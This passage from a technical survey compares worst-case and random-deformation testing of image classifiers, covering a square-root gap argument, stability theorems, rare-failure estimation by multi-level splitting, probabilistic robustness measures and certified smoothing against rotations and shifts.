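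If this is right, training on the worst draws should help. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training picture and trained only on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long. Accuracy on the grid rose from 59% to 69% on CIFAR-10 and from 33% to 53% on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret because ordinary augmentation had also lowered that network's accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points, while training on the worst of ten draws did not.

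Training on random draws can produce more worst-case robustness than these results suggest if the training objective changes. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for differences between the predicted probabilities for a picture and a randomly transformed copy. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy on the grid from 58.3% to 73.5%, compared with 71.2% for training on the worst of ten. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Yang and colleagues chose its weight using grid accuracy on the test pictures.

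Random transformations also help after training. Engstrom and colleagues had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each image and took the most common label. For the augmented CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy on the grid from 59% to 70%. An adversary still chooses the first transformation but can't control the random ones that follow, so the network's reliability on typical transformations partly protects it against chosen ones.

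### Why more freedom widens the gap

A short calculation shows how far apart the average and the worst case should be for smooth deformations. Take a maximum-entropy field with k coefficients in total, counting both components. Multiply each coefficient by √(i² + j²) and call the results a₁, …, a_k. These numbers are independent and have equal variance, and the gradient norm of the field is proportional to the sum of their squares. If the deformation is small enough for the output to respond linearly, the change in m is

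m(τx) − m(x) ≈ b₁a₁ + … + b_k a_k,

where the slopes b₁, …, b_k depend on the network and the picture.

Now compare fields of the same strength by fixing a₁² + … + a_k² = A². All directions of (a₁, …, a_k) are equally likely, so each a_i² averages A²/k, and the products of different coefficients average zero. This gives

average squared change = A²(b₁² + … + b_k²)/k.

The change is largest when the coefficients are proportional to the slopes, and then

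largest squared change = A²(b₁² + … + b_k²).

The worst-case squared change is therefore k times the average, a factor of √k in amplitude, whatever the slopes are. At c = 3, each component has 4 modes, so k = 8 and the amplitudes differ by a factor of about 2.8. At c = 15, each component has 162 modes, so k = 324 and the factor is 18.

Suppose a random field at c = 15 typically changes m by 0.5 and the correct label leads by 3. To flip the label, a random field would have to produce six times its typical change, which happens about once in a billion draws. The worst field of the same strength changes m by 9, which is more than enough to flip the label. If the typical change were the same at c = 3, the worst field would change m by only 1.4, which is too little to flip it.

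The number of coefficients also determines how close random draws come to the worst case. In the linear model, the best of 1,000 draws typically reaches nearly 90% of the largest possible change at a cut-off of c = 3, but only about 18% at c = 15. A tester can therefore estimate the worst case by sampling when the cut-off is low, but needs a directed search to get close when it is high.

The factor k applies to a single score difference. Deformation sensitivity D_f adds up the squared changes of all the scores, and a random field is more likely to change at least one of them. For ten scores at c = 15, the ratio of worst to average ranges from 32, if the scores respond to different combinations of coefficients, to 324, if they all respond to the same one.

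Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) derived a similar square-root law for pixel noise. If the boundary between classes is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as long as adversarial noise to change the label, where d is the number of pixel values (√d is about 390 for a 224 × 224 colour image). Smooth deformations have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixel noise, so the gap between their average and worst cases should be much smaller.

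ADef's results are consistent with this. Blurring the deformation field leaves it with fewer independent values, and the attack weakens as the blur widens. For Inception-v3's 299-pixel input, the field has roughly 14,000 independent values at a blur width of σ = 1 and 220 at σ = 8. This evidence is only indirect because ADef limits the largest displacement instead of the gradient norm.

### Where the linear model fails

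The linear model assumes that displacements are small compared with the details of the image. Once a thin line has moved by more than its own width, moving it further hardly changes the pixels where it used to be. The network's gradient also changes as the deformation grows. ADef needed about four steps on ImageNet rather than the single step that a linear response would require, so the approximation is already inexact at displacements of half a pixel.

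The model can overestimate or underestimate the worst case. Scores may level off, so that the worst deformation has less effect than predicted. Fields that concentrate their gradient at one spot may fold there, and excluding them also lowers the maximum. But if the output rises and falls many times over the permitted range, the worst case can be far more than k times the average, because a search can find the highest of many peaks.

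Rotations and shifts are an example of this last case. They have three parameters, so the linear model predicts amplitudes that differ by a factor of only 1.7, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 61% to 3% on CIFAR-10. But rotating a 32-pixel image by 30 degrees moves the middle of an edge by about 8 pixels, which is much too far for a linear approximation. This probably also explains why following the gradient works for ADef but fails for large rotations. ADef stays close to the original image and has thousands of directions to choose from, whereas a search over three parameters has to move far from the original, and the classifier's output changes unevenly along the way.

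### What the stability theorems guarantee

Theorems can cover deformations that no search has tried. Bietti and Mairal prove a bound that holds for every permitted deformation of every picture. For a representation Φ with n layers,

‖Φ(τx) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ [C₁(1 + n) ‖∇τ‖_∞ + (C₂/σ_n) ‖τ‖_∞] ‖x‖.

Here ‖τ‖_∞ is the largest displacement in the image, ‖∇τ‖_∞ is the largest gradient of the displacement, and σ_n is the width over which the last layer averages. Wide averaging makes the second term small, so shifting the whole image has little effect. It doesn't reduce the first term, where C₁ grows roughly as the cube of the filter size, which favours small filters.

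The theorem has several conditions:

- The gradient of the field is nowhere larger than ½.
- Each layer's filters are at most a fixed multiple of the previous layer's averaging width.
- The picture has already passed through some smoothing, as it does in a camera.
- No layer increases the distance between two inputs.

Trained networks generally violate the last condition. If each layer can stretch distances by some factor, the bound grows by the product of these factors. Ten layers that each double distances would weaken the bound about a thousandfold, making it useless in practice.

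The theorem's limit on the gradient also excludes many random fields. For a 32-pixel image with δ = 1, the formula for folds gives a median maximum gradient of about 0.4 at c = 3 and 1.7 at c = 15, so the theorem can cover some draws at c = 3 but almost none at c = 15.

Nicola and Trapasso (2021), in *On the Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, do without any condition on the gradient. Their deformations may fold, tear or move each pixel independently. In return, they assume that the picture has no detail finer than some scale s and that the network is Lipschitz, which means that its output never changes by more than L times the change in the picture. For two-dimensional pictures, they prove

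‖Φ(τx) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · L · (‖τ‖_∞/s) · ‖x‖.

They also prove a version for random fields, which bounds the mean squared change:

mean of ‖Φ(τx) − Φ(x)‖² ≤ C′ · L² · (mean of |τ|²/s²) · ‖x‖².

The bound now uses the mean squared displacement instead of the largest displacement, so a field that occasionally moves a point very far no longer makes it useless. It also requires the length of the displacement to have the same distribution at every point. The maximum-entropy fields do not meet this condition, because they are zero at the edge of the picture and largest near the centre. Blurred noise meets it away from the edges.

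The bound on the mean does not reproduce the factor of k between average and worst case. The Lipschitz constant L describes the network's most sensitive direction, which is the worst case, so a bound that contains L will usually be far too loose for random fields. The theorem also cannot explain why trained networks respond less to deformations than to noise. A program that returns the picture unchanged has L = 1 and satisfies both inequalities, but it is not especially insensitive to deformations. Bietti and Mairal's bound is more informative here because it depends on how the layers average.

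That bound requires a small gradient as well as a small displacement, and the gradient condition is hard to remove. *Stability of the Scattering Transform for Deformations with Minimal Regularity* (Nicola and Trapasso, 2022) constructs a sequence of increasingly fine one-dimensional signals and deformations for the scattering network. Along this sequence, the displacement shrinks towards zero while the steepest gradient stays the same, and the change in the output never falls below a fixed value. Even a network designed for stability can therefore be sensitive to very small movements of very fine detail.

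### Which test suits which purpose

The security case for worst-case testing is strong. An attacker can try ten random rotations and shifts using only the network's outputs, without knowing its parameters, and this reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 20%.

Passing a worst-case deformation test does not make a classifier secure. An attacker can also change pixel values, and Engstrom and colleagues found that the damage from pixel attacks roughly adds to the damage from rotations and shifts. Resistance to one attack also may not carry over to another. Training on pixel attacks made Alaifari and colleagues' MNIST networks much harder to fool with ADef, which succeeded only 7% and 20% of the time, but in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments the same kind of training lowered an MNIST network's accuracy on the grid of rotations and shifts from 26% to 1%. The test may also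 be too weak. Under the gradient search, the standard CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy appeared to be 63%, when the true figure was at most 3%.

Average performance is the obvious measure for natural variation, and Alaifari and colleagues accept that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur in practice. But calculating that average requires the distribution of natural deformations, which nobody knows. A worst-case test doesn't require it, because a classifier that correctly classifies every deformation in a set will do so under any distribution over that set, including the one users produce.

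Classifying the same object repeatedly also brings everyday use closer to the worst case. A camera that films an object for ten seconds may take 300 pictures of it from slightly different angles. If one wrong label is enough to trigger an alarm or braking, the chance that at least one of many draws fails matters more than the failure rate for a single draw. If the system takes a majority vote over the frames, the average failure rate is again more useful.

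A worst-case score is a poor substitute for an average one, because a change in training can improve one and harm the other. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained networks with a penalty on units that respond mainly to one class. In a ResNet18, the penalty raised average accuracy on images with common corruptions from 13.5% to 17% but made the network more vulnerable to adversarial changes to pixel values. They did not search for worst-case deformations, so the same conflict may not arise for deformations. The result is still a good reason to measure both scores instead of inferring one from the other.

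### Searching for changes that the network ignores

One can also search for the largest change that does not affect the output, as *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) does with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze.

The method starts with a reference picture to which a chosen unit of the network responds strongly, such as the output unit for "cup". A separate network generates new pictures from lists of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm varies these lists and keeps the ones that best meet two goals: a picture far from the reference, and a response close to the original one. Distance can be measured between pixels or between the values in an inner layer. The search needs no gradients, so it could also work on neurons in an animal's visual system. It finds adversarial pictures when the two goals are reversed.

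Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist pixel attacks. The pictures it found were further from the reference in pixel distance than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, yet the unit's response fell by only 34% on average. Strong rotations, shifts and changes of size altered the pixels less but reduced the response more. Maximising the distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a deep layer mainly changed the pose or viewpoint.

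The search covers everything the generator can draw, so it does not isolate deformations, and a 34% drop is not strict invariance. But the search can reveal a fault that low sensitivity scores hide. A standard ResNet50 still responded to a "cup" that people often could not recognise. Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort the pictures into 12 categories, and the participants did much worse with pictures made for this network than with those made for the attack-resistant one, especially when the search had maximised the distance in pixels.

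The linear model suggests that deformations would offer plenty of room for such a search. With k coefficients, a single score difference stays constant along k − 1 independent directions, or 323 of 324 at c = 15. Even if all ten scores have to stay fixed, at least 314 directions remain. Small deformations along most of these directions probably leave the object recognisable. For larger deformations, a tester would have to ask people whether the label still fits.

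## Estimating failure rates from random deformations

A deformation test can also estimate how often a random deformation changes a picture's label. For a picture x and a stated distribution over displacement fields τ, the failure probability is

p(x) = probability that the label of τx differs from the label of x.

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses 1 − p(x) and calls it probabilistic robustness. It can be read as the long-run share of independent draws that preserve the label.

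The average change in the output does not determine p. Take again a correct label that leads by 3, and random fields that change the lead by 0.25 in mean square. If the changes follow a bell curve centered at zero, the label flips about once in a billion draws. But the mean square is also 0.25 if 99 of 100 deformations have no effect and the other lowers the lead by 5, in which case p is 1%. Since a failure requires a squared change of at least 9, a mean square of 0.25 guarantees only that p is at most 0.25/9, or about 2.8%. Relative sensitivity R_f, a ratio of such averages or medians, can hide rare failures in the same way.

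### One picture and a whole test set

The failure rate over a test set is the average of p(x) over its pictures. A rate of 1% may mean that every picture fails under one deformation in a hundred, or that one picture in a hundred fails under all of them. A majority vote over several deformed copies would remove nearly all the failures in the first case and none in the second. A tester has to sample many deformations of each picture to distinguish the two cases.

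*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that "probabilistic robustness" is often ambiguous because there is more than one way to choose what counts as random. Its own measure, tower robustness, is the probability of a correct prediction in a randomly chosen neighbourhood, meaning the set of slightly altered versions of an input. Anyone reporting a failure rate should likewise say whether it refers to one picture or a population of pictures.

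### What a test without failures shows

If each of N independent draws fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If N random deformations of a picture produce no failures, the test supports a failure rate below about 3/N. If the true rate were above this bound, at least 95% of such tests would have found a failure. With N = 500, the bound is about 0.6%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure. At 1,000 pictures per second, that is 50 minutes for a single picture and nearly a year for a test set of 10,000. A single failure among the N draws raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

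The same formula gives the chance of finding a failure. At least one of k draws fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a classifier fails on 1% of the random deformations of a picture (p = 1%), ten draws (k = 10) have a 9.6% chance of including a failure. A test that takes the worst of ten draws, like the one by Engstrom and colleagues, will therefore pass such a picture about nine times out of ten. Raising the chance of finding a failure to 95% takes 299 draws.

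Counting repeated draws on the same pictures as independent evidence about new pictures can make the bound look better than it is. Suppose a tester draws 200 deformations of each of 500 randomly chosen pictures and finds no failures in 100,000 runs. The bound on the failure rate for new pictures is 0.6%. Treating all the runs as independent would wrongly give 0.003%. If 0.6% of all pictures failed under every deformation, a sample of 500 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, however many deformations the tester tried on each.

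The other mistake is to give each picture its own 95% bound and then treat all the bounds as correct. Among 500 pictures, some may well be wrong. For all 500 bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99.99% confidence, which raises the bound from 3/N to about 9.2/N.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more draws than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of the rate p, a tester needs about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million if p is one in a million. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of draws with multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones.

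Let s be the highest score of any other label minus the score of the original label, so that the label changes when s reaches zero. The method would apply to deformations as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 random fields and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that a tenth of the fields reach. The probability of reaching it is then about 0.1.
3. Discard the other fields, and refill the set with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
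4. Alter each copy in many small random steps, undoing any step that takes s below the level. The steps must otherwise preserve the original distribution.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set, and continue until the level reaches zero. Multiply the fractions from all the levels.

If five levels each keep a tenth of the fields and 30% of the final set has s ≥ 0, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. For maximum-entropy fields, a suitable small step multiplies each coefficient by 0.995 and adds 0.1 times a fresh random draw, which leaves the coefficient's Gaussian distribution unchanged.

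The main setting in the paper uses 10,000 samples and 1,000 small steps per level. Each step requires one run of the network per sample, so a level takes about 10 million runs. At p = 10⁻⁶, the total is roughly 50 million runs, about half as many as plain sampling needs for a 10% error. At p = 10⁻¹², it is about 110 million, compared with 100 trillion for plain sampling. The method is therefore most useful for very rare failures.

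Webb and colleagues tested multi-level splitting on a small network that uses six inputs to predict whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already established which of 500 properties of this network could fail. Multi-level splitting found a failure for all 172 that could, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed the eight rarest. A typical run of multi-level splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

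They then estimated how often noise changes a network's label for pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, drawing every pixel's change uniformly from a fixed range. The estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. The largest network had about 2 million parameters. None of these experiments used deformations, but the method needs only a distribution to sample from and a way to compute s.

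If a picture has no failures, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running estimate falls below a preset minimum and report a rate of zero. Finding a failure proves that failures exist, but a reported rate of zero does not prove that there are none. The surviving samples may all have climbed towards a high value of s that is still below zero, while the failures lie in a separate region. This is a realistic risk for deformations because rotations and shifts produce many separate peaks in the loss. Repeating the runs from new random draws would reveal some of these errors, as would comparing the results with plain sampling at strengths where failures are common.

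*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) adopts the same failure probability and treats lowering it as the aim of training.

### Measures between the average and the worst case

A tester may care about rare failures without wanting a single extreme deformation to decide the result. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a family of measures for this purpose. If ℓ(τ) is the loss on a picture after deformation τ, the measure is

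(average over τ of ℓ(τ)^q)^(1/q).

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose the loss is 5 for one deformation in a hundred and 0.1 for the rest. The measure is then 0.15 at q = 1, 3.2 at q = 10 and 4.8 at q = 100. If only one deformation in a million has the high loss, the values are 0.1, 1.3 and 4.4. Raising q therefore gives more weight to rarer failures.

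Plain sampling underestimates the measure at high q because it rarely includes the few deformations that dominate the average. Rice and colleagues instead start with ordinary draws and gradually shift the sampling towards high losses, weighting deformations in proportion to ℓ^t as t rises from 0 to q. They estimate the measure as the geometric mean of the losses sampled during this shift.

They tested pixel noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested spatial transformations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, combining horizontal flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, rescaling by up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels. The table gives their estimates for a network with standard training and one trained on random transformations from the same set. The last column shows the highest loss the sampler found for each image, averaged over the images. The highest loss found may be below the true maximum.

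| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 | 5.625 |
| Random transformations | 0.186 | 0.879 | 1.615 | 1.711 | 2.021 |

Training on random transformations lowered the loss by roughly 60% at every q, so in this comparison the choice of measure does not affect which network looks better. The choice does matter for pixel noise on CIFAR-10. There, a network trained on worst-case noise had a higher loss than one trained on random noise at q = 1 (0.733 against 0.405) and q = 10 (0.734 against 0.546), but a lower loss at q = 100 (0.743 against 1.490).

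However, the exponent q has no obvious practical meaning. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and propose limiting the failure rate instead. They choose a tolerance ρ and count a picture as a success if the classifier is correct on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of random perturbations. The share of such pictures is the quantile accuracy, ProbAcc(ρ). With ρ = 0.01, a picture still counts as a success if the classifier fails on up to 1% of its perturbations.

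To train for this goal, they minimise the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of each picture's perturbations, estimating this average from random draws. The next table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent. All perturbations are pixel noise of at most 8/255 of the brightness range, and adversarial training means training on noise found by a gradient search.

| Training | Unchanged pictures | Random noise | Worst noise found | ProbAcc(0.01) |
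|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 91.3 | 1.3 | 79.2 |
| Adversarial | 84.4 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 82.3 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 93.8 | 0.7 | 88.6 |

The network trained for probabilistic robustness is clearly the best of the three at handling random noise. It classifies almost nine in ten pictures correctly under 99% of the random noise. However, an attacker who searches for noise that fools the network succeeds on more than 99% of pictures.

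Robey and colleagues also show, for linear classifiers and two classes with bell-shaped distributions, why allowing a few failures can reduce accuracy so little. With d input dimensions, the gap between the best probabilistically robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but it need not shrink when ρ = 0. The geometry is the same as in the square-root law for random and adversarial pixel noise, so smooth deformations with a low cut-off would benefit less because they have few degrees of freedom.

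Estimating ProbAcc for small ρ also takes many draws per picture. If a picture's true failure rate is 2%, then about 40% of the time at most one of 100 draws will fail, and the picture will appear to meet a 1% limit.

### Failure rates under a different distribution

Estimates from plain sampling hold only for the sampled distribution. For example, three million maximum-entropy deformations without a failure provide no evidence about rotations of the whole frame, because that distribution never produces them. The bound on the failure rate also does not apply to a higher cut-off or a larger displacement.

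If no deformation is more than B times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most B times the rate in the test. But B can be enormous even when the two distributions look similar. Suppose both are maximum-entropy distributions, and the temperature in use is 20% lower than in the test. With k coefficients, B is then 1.25^(k/2), which is 2.4 for the eight coefficients at c = 3 and about 5 × 10¹⁵ for the 324 at c = 15. If the temperature in use is higher than in the test, no finite B exists. The weaker deformations at a lower temperature would probably cause fewer failures in practice, but that is an assumption about the network and does not follow from the sample.

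Recent work on probabilistic robustness has begun to address this dependence, mostly for pixel noise. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) notes that evaluations with random perturbations rely mainly on isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines robustness over random changes within a fixed distance of the original scan, so its results also depend on how those changes are sampled. There appears to be no comparable study of smooth random deformations from 2025 or 2026.

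### Averaging predictions over random deformations

Random deformations can also become part of the classifier. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, build on randomised smoothing, a technique that replaces a classifier f by its average prediction over random perturbations. For a family of deformations with parameters φ, such as the angle of a rotation, their smoothed classifier is

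g(x) = average over random φ of f(x deformed by φ),

where f returns a probability for each label. This average yields a guarantee for every deformation within a certain radius, including those that an attacker chooses.

For example, suppose g averages over rotation angles drawn uniformly between −30 and 30 degrees and gives the top label a probability of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1. Turning the picture by 6 degrees shifts the range to −24 to 36 degrees, which overlaps 90% of the old range. The top label can therefore lose at most 0.1, and the runner-up can gain at most 0.1. Each degree of rotation closes the initial gap of 0.8 by at most 1/30, so the label cannot change under a rotation of less than 24 degrees.

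In general, let p_A be the average probability of the top label and p_B that of the runner-up. If each parameter is uniform between −λ and λ, the label of g stays the same for every change ξ of the parameters with

|ξ₁| + |ξ₂| + … ≤ λ(p_A − p_B).

For Gaussian parameters with standard deviation σ, the condition is

√(ξ₁² + ξ₂² + …) ≤ (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability p.

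The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may still fail on some deformations within the radius, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running f many times for each picture. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, also stresses that smoothing produces a new classifier and certifies that one. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sets the parameters of a single deformation of the original picture. If the attacker supplies an already deformed picture, g deforms and interpolates it a second time, and the theorem does not cover the resulting differences exactly.

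Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by sampling, which introduces error here too. Alfarra and colleagues estimate a lower bound on p_A from 100,000 random deformations and accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. Even if all 100,000 deformations give the same label, the lower bound is only about 1 − 6.9/100,000. With Gaussian parameters, this limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

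The original network must also classify randomly deformed pictures well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the original network is not robust to the random noise. For this reason, Alfarra and colleagues trained their networks on the kind of random deformations they wanted to certify. The table gives the certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test pictures that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size.

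| Dataset | Rotation | Certified, % | Shift | Certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 96.9 | up to 5 pixels | 99.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 91.8 | up to 5 pixels | 88.8 |
| ImageNet | up to 10° | 39.0 | up to 5 pixels | 48.2 |

These guarantees apply to the individual test pictures. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) observe in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* that there is still little research on guarantees for the whole distribution of inputs. Their own such bound covers pixel noise rather than deformations.

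The guarantee becomes much weaker when the deformation has more parameters. If every pixel can move independently, a CIFAR-10 deformation has 2,048 of them. Alfarra and colleagues certified about 60% of the pictures at a radius of 2 pixels, but that radius limits the combined length of all the displacements. If the movement is spread evenly over the 1,024 pixels, each can move by only a sixteenth of a pixel. A typical test deformation with δ = 1 has a combined length of 32.

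Building deformation fields from broad waves reduces the number of parameters. Alfarra and colleagues also used the lowest-frequency cosine waves, with eight coefficients in total, and certified about 80% of CIFAR-10 images for deformations whose coefficient vector has length at most 0.2. They found this set of deformations hard to interpret, so they showed examples, some of which look like ripples.

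Their theorem would also apply to maximum-entropy fields if the coefficients were rescaled to equal variance, as in the linear model. The radius would then be a limit on the gradient norm, and smoothing over these fields would certify every field within the cut-off that meets this limit. If p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the limit is 2.33/√k of the norm of a typical random draw, or 82% at c = 3 but only 13% at c = 15.
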